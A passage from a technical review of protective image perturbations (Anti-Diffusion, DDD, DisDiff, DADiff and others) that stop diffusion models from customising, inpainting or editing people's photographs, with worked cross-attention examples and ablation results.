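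No perturbation can reach this target if $M$ contains the weights after the softmax, because each position's weights are positive and sum to 1. The smallest sum of squares for a position is 1/77, reached when all 77 weights are equal. With three tokens, for example, weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 have a sum of squares of about 0.65, while equal weights have 0.33. If the code takes the scores before the softmax, they can all be zero, which also produces equal weights. The loss therefore flattens the attention in both cases, so every position receives nearly the same average of the value vectors and the prompt can no longer act differently on the face and the background.

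The start marker may account for most of this loss. Yi and colleagues measured a weight of more than 0.9 for it in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the square of that weight alone adds more than 0.81 to the sum of squares. If version 2.1 behaves similarly, PGD would mainly move attention from the start marker to the other tokens.

The choice of target made only a modest difference. A map of zeros gave an FDFR of 0.62 and an ISM of 0.15, random noise gave 0.58 and 0.17, and a diagonal matrix gave 0.59 and 0.15.

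### What the fitting adds to Anti-Diffusion

An ablation with DreamBooth separates the effect of the fitted embedding from that of the attention loss. The baseline uses the fixed prompt "a photo of a person" and only the denoising loss.

| Version | FDFR | ISM | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.22 | 37.63 |
| Fitted embedding | 0.52 | 0.19 | 40.34 |
| Attention loss | 0.53 | 0.22 | 38.45 |
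| Both | 0.62 | 0.15 | 40.46 |

The full method scores 0.62 in FDFR, compared with 0.55 if the gains from its two parts added up, so most of the improvement appears only when the parts work together. This may be because flattening the attention does more damage when the embedding describes the photograph, since the links between tokens and image regions are then stronger. However, the paper does not report how much scores vary between runs, and differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance. The fall in ISM from 0.22 to 0.19 is better evidence that fitting helps by itself.

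Protection with a fitted embedding still depends on the exploiter's identifier. On CelebA-HQ, Anti-Diffusion's FDFR was 0.58 when the exploiter used "sks", 0.29 with "dbz" and 0.22 with "t@t". Anti-DreamBooth's fell similarly, from 0.54 to 0.21 and 0.17. Like the ADAF method of Wu and colleagues, Anti-Diffusion doesn't use an identifier, so its lower scores are further evidence that some identifiers are harder to protect against than "sks". On VGGFace2, its FDFR was 0.62 with both "sks" and "dbz" and fell only with "t@t", to 0.46.

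The attention loss is also meant to disrupt editing tools such as MasaCtrl and DiffEdit, which change a picture according to a prompt without fine-tuning and rely on the model's attention or its response to text. On 50 pictures that these tools could normally edit well, *Anti-Diffusion* used CLIP scores to measure how closely the edited pictures matched the requested changes. For DiffEdit, the score fell from 27.65 without protection to 26.69 with Anti-DreamBooth and 25.25 with Anti-Diffusion. For MasaCtrl, Anti-DreamBooth barely changed the score (27.44 to 27.42), while Anti-Diffusion lowered it to 26.44.

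### Keeping the fit close to real words

An embedding that minimises the denoising loss may not describe the image meaningfully, because with tens of thousands of numbers to adjust, the search can exploit quirks of the denoiser that lower the loss for one image and mean nothing elsewhere. Son, Lee and Woo (2024) address this in *Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression* by tying the fit to real tokens. Their method, DDD, protects against inpainting, in which a user keeps part of a picture, such as a face, and has the model fill in the rest from a prompt.

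DDD fits the look-up vectors that enter the text encoder, not the embedding that comes out. Before each step, it replaces every vector with that of the nearest token in the dictionary, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original vector:

$$v_{k+1}=v_k-\alpha\,\nabla L\big(\tau(\mathrm{Proj}(v_k))\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Proj}$ replaces a vector with the nearest token, and $\tau$ is the text encoder. Suppose a vector lies between "face" and "portrait" but slightly nearer to "face". The model receives "face" until enough steps have moved the vector closer to "portrait". The technique comes from PEZ, a 2023 method for recovering readable prompts from images.

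Son and colleagues argue that these jumps between tokens stop "any adversarial build-up". By "adversarial" they mean an embedding that lowers the loss without describing the image, whereas DADiff's adversarial embedding raises the loss on purpose. In Son and colleagues' sample pictures, an embedding fitted without projection soon overfits, while the projected one settles on stable features. PAP and Anti-Diffusion lack this safeguard, though PAP fits its embedding too briefly for it to stray far.

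The fitted prompt $c^*$ then helps to define what a correct result looks like inside the model. DDD runs the inpainter many times on the original picture $C$ with different random noise and averages the outputs $H$ of the self-attention layers, where image positions exchange information with one another:

$$\phi(C,c^*)=\mathbb{E}_{z_T,\,t}\left[H(z_T,C,c^*,t)\right]$$

The timesteps cluster around 720 out of 1,000, an early stage of generation at which the overall layout takes shape. PGD then moves the protected picture's features as far as possible from this average:

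$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert \phi(C,c^*)-H(z_T,C+\delta,c^*,t)\rVert_2^2$$

Restricting the attack to a narrow range of timesteps reduces the time and memory it needs. DDD takes under six minutes and 16 GB of graphics memory, compared with 19 minutes and 25 GB for PhotoGuard, which backpropagates through several denoising steps.

DDD disrupted inpainting more than PhotoGuard in tests on 381 pairs of pictures and prompts. In a survey, 31 people compared 20 examples and judged PhotoGuard's results more natural-looking about 94% of the time and closer to the prompt about 92% of the time, so DDD had done more damage. Little of the extra damage comes from fitting the prompt, as an ablation with an empty prompt shows. The table gives the FID between disrupted and normal inpaintings, where higher values mean more disruption.

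| Model used to protect → model used to inpaint | PhotoGuard | DDD, empty prompt | DDD, fitted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 → 1.5 | 66.3 | 111.4 | 119.0 |
| 2.0 → 2.0 | 71.0 | 112.1 | 106.1 |
| 1.5 → 2.0 | 65.8 | 74.6 | 80.5 |
| 2.0 → 1.5 | 63.9 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

When both sides used version 1.5, the fitted prompt accounted for 7.5 of the 52.7 points that DDD gained over PhotoGuard. When both used version 2.0, it made the result worse. When the exploiter used a different version, the total effect was much smaller, but the fitted prompt accounted for a larger share of it, with 5.9 of 14.7 points in one direction and 6.0 of 8.7 in the other. The CLIP scores for these mismatched versions were about 0.274, higher than the 0.26 for undisturbed inpaintings, so the pictures still followed the exploiter's prompt.

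### Searching for the prompt that defeats the protection

The method nearest to the max-min formula appeared later, for image editing. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, periodically pause the pixel attack and look for a change to the prompt embedding that makes the edit work again. If $f$ is the editing model, $y_0$ its result on the unprotected picture and $D$ a measure of the difference between two pictures, the search solves

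$$\min_{\lVert\delta_p\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon_p} D\big(f(x+\delta,\,c+\delta_p),\,y_0\big)$$

PGD on the pixels then increases the same difference with $c+\delta_p$ as the prompt. Because the search uses the protected image, it finds an embedding that weakens the current perturbation's protection, whereas PAP finds one that fits the clean image. The limit $\epsilon_p$ keeps the embedding near the original instruction. Each search restarts from the original embedding, so the changes don't accumulate.

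Zhang and colleagues mainly want protection that works on other models. They reason that each model interprets the same prompt slightly differently, so a perturbation that works across many nearby embeddings should also work on other models. They added their framework, TDAE, to existing attacks and tested it on 100 pictures. They measured the results with LPIPS, a perceptual measure of how much the edited picture differs from the normal edit. Adding TDAE to a PGD attack on the editor InstructPix2Pix raised LPIPS from 0.316 to 0.380, and from 0.245 to 0.275 when the exploiter used Stable Diffusion 3.

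Those gains come only partly from the prompt search, because TDAE also penalises perturbations whose effect changes sharply when the pixels change slightly. When Zhang and colleagues used only this penalty in an attack on the image encoder, which has no prompt to vary, LPIPS rose from 0.380 to 0.398 on InstructPix2Pix and from 0.322 to 0.333 on Stable Diffusion 3.

For newer editors, a few written prompts may be enough. *NullEdit* (2026) optimises each perturbation over eight prompts, with no fitted embedding, and tests it on four others. On the unseen prompts, the perturbations kept 91.2% of their protective effect on Step1X-Edit and 94.5% on Qwen-Image-Edit. *DiE-VL* (2026) also varies the editing instruction, as well as the accompanying system prompt. Li and colleagues had found no benefit from averaging over several prompts with Anti-DreamBooth, but there the exploiter fine-tunes the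 model, whereas these editors are used unchanged.

### An adversarial embedding as a target

The payoff argument concerns the prompt under which the protector raises the loss. It isn't a serious objection to DADiff, because the pixel attack uses the ordinary instance prompt rather than the adversarial embedding. The embedding is used only to set a target. The perturbation should make the cross-attention outputs under the ordinary prompt resemble those that the adversarial embedding produces on the clean photograph.

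In the example with two perturbations, this means staying in the column of a prompt that the exploiter might really use and looking there for pixels that reproduce the failure in the other column. If they do, the loss rises under the ordinary prompt too. A badly fitting embedding can therefore be a useful target even when it is a poor condition to attack under.

However, small changes to the pixels must be able to reproduce the target's effect, and reproducing it in the attention layers must spoil the output. The target should also work better than one that needs no adversarial search, such as the flat attention in Anti-Diffusion. A protector could combine the two uses of prompt space by attacking under a fitted embedding while imitating an adversarial one, but neither DADiff nor the fitting methods do this.

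## How a prompt can steer a pixel perturbation through cross-attention

The prompt acts on the image through cross-attention inside the denoiser, so changing the pixels might reproduce a failure there that was found by changing the prompt. However, the keys and values come from the prompt, so a pixel perturbation can change only the queries.

Protection methods use this in different ways. DisDiff erases the link between the image and the token that names the subject. Universal Image Immunization makes the image respond to a chosen prompt as a picture of something else would. DADiff perturbs the image so that the normal prompt gives the same result as an adversarial embedding gives with the clean image. Of the three, DADiff depends most on how well a change in the queries can substitute for a change in the prompt. A small example shows the limits of this substitution.

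### What the pixels can copy

This example uses invented numbers for one image position and a prompt with two tokens, "sks" and "photo". The keys are (1, 0) for "sks" and (0, 1) for "photo", and each token's value equals its key. The position's query on the clean image is (2, 0), so the scores are 2 and 0 (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$). The softmax turns them into weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

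| Image | Prompt | Query | Weights for "sks" and "photo" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Normal | (2, 0) | 0.88, 0.12 | (0.88, 0.12) |
| Clean | Keys swapped | (2, 0) | 0.12, 0.88 | (0.12, 0.88) |
| Perturbed | Normal | (0, 2) | 0.12, 0.88 | (0.12, 0.88) |
| Clean | Value of "sks" changed to (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.88, 0.12 | (−0.88, 0.12) |

In the second row, an attacker has swapped the keys in the prompt, so the position reads mostly from "photo". In the third row, the prompt is normal, but the perturbation has changed the query and produces exactly the same output, so the layers that follow receive the same input in both cases.

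Under the normal prompt, the perturbation cannot reach the target in the last row, because every possible output is a weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so neither of its numbers can be negative. The perturbation gets closest, measured by cosine similarity, by giving "photo" nearly all the weight. The output is then almost (0, 1), and its similarity to the target is 0.13, up from −0.96 for the clean image. A program that maximises this similarity would therefore appear to make great progress, even though the position never receives a value near −0.88 and reading only from "photo" may do no harm.

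A real layer has 77 tokens and several parallel sets of queries, keys and values, so a pixel perturbation can produce a wider range of outputs. Each set can still produce only weighted averages of the values that the normal prompt supplies. Unlike the prompt, pixels can change the query differently at every position, whereas all positions share the same prompt embedding.

The start marker takes most of the attention weight in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so an adversarial embedding that changes the marker's value may do the most damage. It may also be the hardest to reproduce with a pixel perturbation, because no query can produce the same effect under a normal prompt. An embedding that changes the keys would be easier to reproduce.

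### Erasing and misdirecting attention

A perturbation that only has to weaken an existing link avoids this difficulty because it needs no values from another prompt. In *Disrupting Diffusion*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) found that after DreamBooth training on unprotected photographs, the model's attention map for "sks" covers the person's face, while the map for "person" becomes less prominent. Their method, DisDiff, perturbs the photographs to stop the "sks" map from covering the face.

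DisDiff averages the maps from all layers with 16 by 16 positions and smooths the result, so that a single strong position can't dominate. It then calculates the share of the squared weights that belongs to "sks". With $m_s$ for the map of that token, $m_i$ for the map of token $i$ and $A$ for the weights in a map,

$$E(m_s)=\frac{\sum_{A\in m_s}A^2}{\sum_i\sum_{A\in m_i}A^2},\qquad L_{CAE}=\big(1-E(m_s)\big)^2$$

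The attack pushes the share towards zero by raising $L_{CAE}$. In the worked example, changing the query lowers the share of "sks" from 0.98 to 0.02 and raises the loss from 0.0003 to 0.96. The result depends on which tokens the sum includes. If it included the start marker, "sks" would have a tiny share before any attack, leaving almost nothing to remove. The paper defines the maps for the words of the prompt, so the code may leave the marker out.

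The full objective is the DreamBooth loss plus 0.1 times $L_{CAE}$. DisDiff alternates between training a surrogate and attacking it, as Anti-DreamBooth does, and adds a schedule for the size of each PGD step:

$$h(t)=\tfrac12\left(\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}+1\right)$$

where $T$ is the largest timestep. A pixel moves by the full 0.005 at the smallest timesteps, by half that in the middle and hardly at all at the end. Liu and colleagues chose this shape because the gradient is larger and more concentrated on the face when the image contains little noise. At large timesteps, the attention for "sks" drifts to areas that have nothing to do with the person's identity.

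The experiments covered 50 people from VGGFace2 at a pixel budget of 0.05. Every perturbation was made using the prompt "a photo of sks person". In the table, higher FDFR and lower ISM mean stronger protection.

| Exploiter's training prompt | Generation prompt | Anti-DreamBooth | DisDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of sks person" | "a photo of sks person" | FDFR 0.62, ISM 0.32 | FDFR 0.77, ISM 0.27 |
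| "a photo of sks person" | "a dslr portrait of sks person" | FDFR 0.72, ISM 0.27 | FDFR 0.95, ISM 0.06 |
| "a photo of t@t person" | "a photo of t@t person" | FDFR 0.60, ISM 0.34 | FDFR 0.73, ISM 0.28 |
| "a photo of t@t person" | "a dslr portrait of t@t person" | FDFR 0.41, ISM 0.31 | FDFR 0.71, ISM 0.25 |
| "a dslr portrait of sks person" | "a photo of sks person" | FDFR 0.01, ISM 0.16 | FDFR 0.05, ISM 0.20 |

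On CelebA-HQ, with a larger budget of 0.07, the gain was smaller, with FDFR rising from 0.56 to 0.62 for the first prompt and from 0.48 to 0.55 for the portrait prompt. These gains come partly from the step-size schedule, since an ablation chart shows that attention erasure and the schedule each improve on Anti-DreamBooth.

Protection survived the change from "sks" to "t@t", although the perturbation was meant to erase only "sks". Liu and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which makes the weights at each position sum to 1. They argue that erasing "sks" increases the other tokens' weights and so erases "t@t" as well. This doesn't follow, because "t@t" was not in the prompt while the program computed the perturbation, and its weight depends on how its own key matches the perturbed queries. If its key resembles that of "sks", the same queries would give both little weight. The table also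 shows that the transfer doesn't require erasure. With the plain prompt, Anti-DreamBooth, which has no erasure loss, fell from 0.62 to 0.60, less than DisDiff did.

A perturbation can also send attention to the wrong place. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this for editing tools that follow a written instruction. Its method, Dual Attention-Guided Noise Perturbation (DANP), first divides the picture into positions that matter to the instruction and positions that don't. An earlier method used a fixed cut-off of 0.02 on the attention map, which picked out only a few scattered spots of a sunset. DANP rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and, at every timestep, automatically chooses the cut-off that gives the two groups the highest combined entropy (a measure of information).

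With $A$ for the attention map, $M$ for a mask that is 1 at relevant positions and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ for multiplication position by position, the perturbation lowers

$$L_{DAA}=\lVert A\odot M\rVert^2-\lVert A\odot(1-M)\rVert^2$$

The first term removes attention from the area to be edited, and the second adds attention everywhere else. DANP combines these terms with a loss that pushes the denoiser's prediction for the perturbed image away from its prediction for the original, and averages the gradients over ten timesteps.

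The test covered 200 pictures, each with the editing instruction used to make the perturbation and five new ones. On the editor InstructPix2Pix, the ablation gave these values, where higher LPIPS means more disruption:

| Version | LPIPS, known instruction | LPIPS, new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction only | 0.451 | 0.430 |
| Attention only | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Both | 0.486 | 0.465 |

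Attention accounts for most of the effect when the instruction is known, and the noise loss adds only 0.004. The noise loss adds 0.010 with new instructions, as one would expect if an attention mask drawn for one instruction fits another less well. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also suggest this. DANP led the best rival by 0.040 with the known instruction (0.622 against 0.582) and by 0.018 with new ones (0.549 against 0.532), although the paper says the lead widened.

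### Weakening the text in video models

Image-to-video models turn a photograph and a prompt into a short clip. Song, Lee and colleagues (*Anti-Prompt*, 2026) noticed that three of them, CogVideoX, LTX-Video and Wan, fail badly without a prompt. The motion gets worse, as expected, but the subject also changes shape and the scene loses its structure. This gave them the idea for a protective perturbation that makes the model behave as if it had no prompt.

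The design of the perturbation depends on how the text enters the model. In CogVideoX, each position in the video attends to the video, the photograph and the text at once, and all three share one softmax. The perturbation reduces the weight on the text by lowering the average score for text tokens before the softmax and raising the average scores for the video and the photograph. LTX-Video has separate cross-attention layers, whose outputs it adds to the features of the video. The perturbation shrinks these additions and enlarges those from self-attention, which doesn't involve the text. For both models, another loss pushes the photograph's latent towards that of a black image.

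Song and colleagues tested 355 images with a budget of 8/255. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rated the videos from 1 to 5, where 5 means the video stays faithful to the photograph.

| Version, on CogVideoX | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | 4.58 |
| Black-image loss only | 4.11 |
| With text suppression | 3.92 |
| With stronger visual attention | 3.59 |
| All three | 3.25 |

Text suppression adds little by itself, and several of the automatic video-quality scores improved slightly. This may be partly because it uses an average, which a perturbation can lower by reducing scores that were already too low to matter, while the few words that steer the video keep their weight. Raising the visual scores weakens all the words together. With prompts that the protector had not seen, the full method scored 2.99, compared with 4.38 for unprotected images and 3.86 for I2VGuard. On LTX-Video,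 its lead over I2VGuard was much smaller, at 3.12 against 3.28 with known prompts. In a separate study, people compared clips from an unprotected image and both protected versions, and chose Anti-Prompt's as the worst 79% of the time.

Song and colleagues' choice of target is useful for the wider question. They deleted the prompt instead of searching for an adversarial one, and confirmed that this spoils the output before trying to reproduce the effect by perturbing the image's pixels.

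### Injecting the content of another prompt

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, use a prompt as a positive guide. They compute a single perturbation that anyone can add to any photograph, and which makes an editing model treat the photograph as, for instance, a tiger. The target consists of a prompt, "tiger", and a picture of a tiger that Stable Diffusion generated. Let $f_\ell(x,c)$ be the output of cross-attention layer $\ell$ for image $x$ and prompt embedding $c$. The injection loss is

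$$L_{inj}=\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert f_\ell(x+\delta,\,c_{tar})-f_\ell(x_{tar},\,c_{tar})\big\rVert_2^2$$

where $x_{tar}$ is the picture of the tiger and $c_{tar}$ the embedding of its prompt. A second loss pushes the perturbed image away from its own original content under its own caption, $c$:

$$L_{sup}=-\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert f_\ell(x+\delta,\,c)-f_\ell(x,\,c)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Both sides of each loss use the same prompt, and therefore the same keys and values. Some image produces the target output under that prompt, so the target doesn't require values that the prompt lacks, unlike the target in the last row of the worked example. The pixel budget may still be too small to reach it.

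Lee and colleagues trained the perturbation on 10,000 captioned images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a budget of 10/255. They then edited 500 new pictures of ten kinds of object, and LPIPS reached 0.606. PhotoGuard's attack on the image encoder reached 0.584, even though it computes a new perturbation for each picture and had a larger budget of 16/255. Injection alone scored 0.585 and suppression alone scored 0.490, so injection accounts for most of the effect. The choice of target made little difference, with LPIPS ranging from 0.576 for the footballer Ronaldo to 0.621 for a mandala.

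They also compared applying the losses to the attention maps, which contain only the weights, with applying them to the attention outputs. The table gives LPIPS for both.

| Losses applied to | Suppression only | Injection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 0.465 | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Attention outputs | 0.490 | 0.585 | 0.606 |

Outputs did better than maps in every column and on nearly all of the paper's other metrics, though for injection alone maps did slightly better on structural similarity. Lee and colleagues argue that the text changes the image features only through the output, which the denoiser adds to them, while a map shows where the model attends but not what it receives there. This fits the worked example, where changing the value of "sks" to (−1, 0) left the weights at 0.88 and 0.12 but changed the output completely.

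But this cannot fully explain their result. Both sides of the injection loss use the same values, so a perturbation that matched the map perfectly would also match the output. The difference must come from partial matches. A loss on the map counts all misplaced weight equally, even weight that has moved between two padding tokens with nearly identical values. Such shifts barely change the output, so a loss on the output mainly measures the shifts that change what a position receives. DADiff compares two different prompts, whose values may differ, so the original argument applies there in full.

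The injected content also appears without the target prompt. When Lee and colleagues edited protected pictures with an empty prompt, the perturbation computed from outputs still produced something like the target, even at a budget of 8/255, while the one computed from maps only distorted the picture. This is the clearest sign that a prompt can steer a perturbation that then works under other prompts. The target prompt, which was not adversarial, guided the calculation together with a picture of the target. No version of the experiment used the picture alone, so it doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

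### DADiff's second stage

DADiff first optimises an adversarial embedding, $c_{adv}$, against the original model. In the second stage, it keeps this embedding fixed and perturbs the photograph. Tang and colleagues combine three losses that the perturbation should increase. The first is the denoising loss under the ordinary instance prompt, $L(\theta,x+\delta,c)$, as in Anti-DreamBooth.

The second loss concerns self-attention. With $s_\ell$ for the output of self-attention layer $\ell$,

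$$L_{SA}=\sum_\ell \mathrm{MSE}\big(s_\ell(x+\delta),\,s_\ell(x)\big)$$

Increasing this mean squared error (MSE) moves the perturbed image's features away from the clean image's. Both sets of features are computed with the instance prompt, and the adversarial embedding is not used.

The embedding enters through the third loss:

$$L_{CA}=\sum_\ell \cos\big(f_\ell(x+\delta,\,c),\;f_\ell(x,\,c_{adv})\big)$$

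The left side uses the perturbed photograph with the normal prompt, as an exploiter would, and the right side uses the clean photograph with the adversarial embedding. Raising the cosine similarity between the two makes the pixel perturbation reproduce the embedding's effect. Both attention losses cover all of the denoiser's upsampling layers.

The whole stage runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune a surrogate model on the person's clean photographs with DreamBooth.
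2. Divide the 1,000 timesteps into 25 segments of 40 and draw one timestep at random from each.
3. At each of the 25 timesteps, add noise and compute the gradients of the losses with respect to the perturbation.
4. Sum the gradients over the segments and combine them into one direction.
5. Move each pixel value by 0.005 according to the sign of its entry, and return it to the budget of 0.05 if it has gone beyond.
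6. After six such pixel steps, fine-tune the surrogate on the perturbed photographs and return to step 1, for 50 rounds in total.

DADiff uses 25 timesteps in each of its 300 pixel steps, so it processes 7,500 noisy versions of a photograph, compared with 300 for Anti-DreamBooth. Tang and colleagues chose the segments because the gradient from a single random timestep changes erratically. In their plots, the losses fluctuate widely with one timestep and rise steadily with 25.

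The pseudocode for both DADiff and DisDiff also leaves out the temporary copy of the surrogate that Anti-DreamBooth uses, so the same model trains on the clean and the perturbed photographs in turn and keeps what it learns from both. An exploiter who has only protected photographs would end up with a different model. The actual code may well follow Anti-DreamBooth's procedure, however.

Step 4 determines how much influence each loss has. DADiff first averages the two attention losses, $L_A=0.5\,L_{CA}+0.5\,L_{SA}$. (The pseudocode attaches the two weights the other way round, which makes no difference while both are 0.5.) It then divides the summed gradient of each part by its L1 norm and combines them:

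$$g=\frac{\sum_b\nabla_\delta L}{\lVert\sum_b\nabla_\delta L\rVert_1}+0.4\,\frac{\sum_b\nabla_\delta L_A}{\lVert\sum_b\nabla_\delta L_A\rVert_1}$$

where $b$ runs over the 25 segments. On average, the attention part is 0.4 times as large as the denoising part. Because step 5 uses only the sign of $g$, attention can change the direction of a pixel's step only where its own gradient is unusually strong or the denoising gradient unusually weak.

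Tang and colleagues normalise the two parts separately because the attention gradients were much larger than the denoising gradient. They don't do the same within $L_A$, where the scales may also differ, since a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1 but a mean squared error has no upper limit and grows with the size of the features. The paper doesn't report the sizes of the self-attention and cross-attention gradients. If the self-attention gradient were ten times as large, equal weights of 0.5 would give the adversarial embedding about a tenth of the influence of self-attention, and $L_A$ as a whole already counts for less than the denoising loss.

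The description of the third loss also varies within the paper. The overview of the method says that the cross-attention outputs for the normal prompt and the adversarial embedding should agree "with adversarial examples", which puts the perturbed photograph on both sides:

$$\cos\big(f_\ell(x+\delta,\,c),\;f_\ell(x+\delta,\,c_{adv})\big)$$

Equation 9 and the text around it put the clean photograph on the right side. The two versions lead to different perturbations. In equation 9, the right side does not depend on the perturbation, so the pixels have to move towards it. In the overview's version, both sides change with the pixels, so they can agree without any failure. For example, a photograph whose positions all attend to a token that the two embeddings share would give the same output for both prompts, whether or not that output is harmful. Equation 9 is the version that matches the idea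 of imitating an adversarial prompt, and it is the one the pseudocode refers to.

Even equation 9 achieves this only if the adversarial embedding differs clearly from the normal one. Under the first stage's update formula as printed, the two are nearly the same. If the cross-attention outputs also hardly change, the target $f_\ell(x,c_{adv})$ is almost the same as $f_\ell(x,c)$, the clean photograph's output under the normal prompt. The loss would then favour perturbations that leave cross-attention unchanged, which would work against the rest of the attack. The suppression loss of Lee and colleagues does the opposite, increasing the distance between the perturbed and clean photographs' outputs. With steps thousands of times larger, which the published pictures suggest, the target would differ clearly from the clean output. Whether the third loss helps or hinders the attack may therefore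 depend on a scaling factor that the paper leaves unclear.

### What carry-over requires

Carry-over means that an adversarial effect found in prompt space makes the pixel perturbation stronger. For this to happen with DADiff's method, the cross-attention outputs that the perturbation imitates must be harmful, a perturbation within the pixel budget must be able to produce them, and the harm must persist after the exploiter's fine-tuning.

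**The target is harmful.** The adversarial embedding raises the denoising loss on the clean photograph, because DADiff optimised it to do so. But the embedding acts on every cross-attention layer, while the perturbation is optimised to match only the outputs of layers in the second half of the denoiser. Cosine similarity also ignores how large the outputs are, so an output with the right direction and a tenth of the length would count as a perfect match. One could test whether matching those layers is enough, without making a perturbation, by running the denoiser on the clean photograph with the normal prompt, replacing those layers' outputs with the ones the adversarial embedding gives, and measuring the denoising loss. If the loss stayed low, even a perfect match would be useless. Tang and colleagues don't report such a test.

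Small perturbations can clearly change attention, but the results below don't show whether they can reach a target produced by another prompt's values. DisDiff's identity score fell from 0.56 without protection to 0.53 at a budget of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.03 and 0.27 at 0.05. In sample pictures from Lee and colleagues, edits began to ignore the original content at about 4/255. Testing whether DADiff's target is within reach would require comparing the cosine similarity before and after the attack with the highest value that any choice of queries could give. Noise also limits the perturbation's effect. At a timestep where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, the noisy latent contains the perturbation at a tenth of its strength, under noise at almost full strength, so the queries can barely respond to it. An adversarial embedding, by contrast, is at full strength at every timestep.

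The harm may not survive fine-tuning. An editing tool receives the protected photograph each time it makes a picture, so the perturbation can disturb the queries directly. A customised model starts each new picture from random noise, so only what it learned from the protected photographs can spoil the result. Fine-tuning also changes the matrices that produce the keys and values, and in many set-ups the text encoder, to lower the loss on those photographs. This training might undo the imitated failure, or it might teach the model a false connection that ruins later pictures. DANP, Anti-Prompt and Universal Image Immunization report strong results, but they don't show which would happen, because all three tested models that had not been fine-tuned on the protected images.

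DisDiff provides some evidence that an attack on attention can remain effective. When the exploiter used LoRA instead of DreamBooth, ISM was 0.43 for unprotected photographs, 0.36 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.21 with DisDiff. With Textual Inversion, which leaves the denoiser unchanged, DisDiff's advantage over Anti-DreamBooth nearly vanished. ISM was then 0.42 for unprotected photographs, 0.27 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.24 with DisDiff.

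DADiff addresses the problem by training its surrogate while it optimises the perturbation, so each update is computed against a denoiser that has already adapted to earlier versions of the perturbation. The adversarial embedding stays fixed, and by the fiftieth round the surrogate may respond to it differently from the original model. Tang and colleagues offer attention maps from customised models as evidence that the damage remains. After training on photographs protected by DADiff, the attention for "sks" no longer concentrates on a face. But those maps come from newly generated pictures, most of which contain no recognisable face. Any protection that removed the face would give similar maps, with or without an adversarial prompt.

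## What the experiments show about the adversarial prompt's contribution

DADiff protected faces better than its rivals in nearly all of its developers' tests, with the largest lead on prompts that the protector had not used. But it differs from those rivals in several ways at once. It computes each pixel step from 25 timesteps, whereas most of them use one. It also disturbs self-attention and steers cross-attention with an adversarial embedding. The ablations suggest that the extra timesteps and the self-attention loss account for most of the improvement. The only test that compares the adversarial embedding with other embeddings conflicts with the other results.

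### Results on unseen prompts

Tang and colleagues chose 16 people from VGGFace2 and 16 from CelebA-HQ, with eight photographs of each person. They kept four of the eight clean for training the surrogate and perturbed the other four. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the protected photographs with DreamBooth for 1,000 steps, as an exploiter would, and generated pictures with five prompts. To protect the photographs, they had used only the prompt "a photo of sks person".

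The competing methods were Anti-DreamBooth, DisDiff, AdvDM and SimAC. AdvDM, a defence against Textual Inversion, runs PGD directly on the denoiser. SimAC extends Anti-DreamBooth by first searching for a range of timesteps where the gradient is large, because the gradient is close to zero at high noise levels (*SimAC*, 2024). It also disturbs the features of three late layers in the denoiser.

The table gives the face detection failure rate (FDFR) for DADiff and for the best rival in each test. Higher values mean stronger protection.

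| Generation prompt | VGGFace2, best rival | VGGFace2, DADiff | CelebA-HQ, best rival | CelebA-HQ, DADiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of sks person" | 0.97 (DisDiff) | 0.99 | 0.98 (DisDiff) | 0.98 |
| "a dslr portrait of sks person" | 0.22 (SimAC) | 0.91 | 0.56 (DisDiff) | 0.88 |
| "… looking at the mirror" | 0.50 (DisDiff) | 1.00 | 1.00 (DisDiff) | 1.00 |
| "… in front of Eiffel tower" | 0.67 (AdvDM) | 0.88 | 0.69 (DisDiff) | 0.88 |
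| "… sitting on the chair" | 0.81 (DisDiff) | 1.00 | 0.99 (SimAC, DisDiff) | 1.00 |

With the protector's own prompt, DisDiff did about as well as DADiff. They differed on the unseen prompts, most of all on the portrait prompt. On CelebA-HQ, there was almost no room to improve on DisDiff with the mirror and chair prompts, because it already prevented nearly every face.

Identity scores (ISM) support the result on VGGFace2, where portraits scored 0.53 without protection, 0.22 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.04 with DADiff. On CelebA-HQ, DADiff's lead looks smaller by this measure, since AdvDM scored 0.06 and DADiff 0.03. The detector found a face in 90% of AdvDM's portraits there, but those faces hardly resembled the victim. The Eiffel tower prompt is a weak test of identity, because even unprotected photographs led to scores of only 0.10 and 0.07.

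In the journal version, Ye and colleagues also checked for side effects. After fine-tuning on protected photographs, the model could still draw a landscape, a cat on a chair, a cityscape in the style of Van Gogh and "a photo of a person" about as well as before. The evidence is only a set of sample pictures, but it suggests that the damage is largely confined to prompts that contain the identifier.

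### Changed identifiers and other training methods

DADiff loses most of its ability to prevent detectable faces when the exploiter changes both the identifier and the generation prompt. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with "asdf" in place of "sks". With the prompt "a photo of asdf person", DADiff's face detection failure rate (FDFR) was still 0.91, compared with 0.88 for DisDiff. With "a dslr portrait of asdf person", DADiff's rate fell to 0.25, meaning that three quarters of the portraits contained a detectable face. It was still the best of the methods, as no other exceeded 0.13 in that test.

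Those faces were poor likenesses, with an ISM of 0.09 against 0.15 for the best rival. Their face quality score (SER-FIQ) was also low, at 0.14, while every rival scored at least 0.60. A victim would therefore still have some protection, though very little if judged by FDFR alone.

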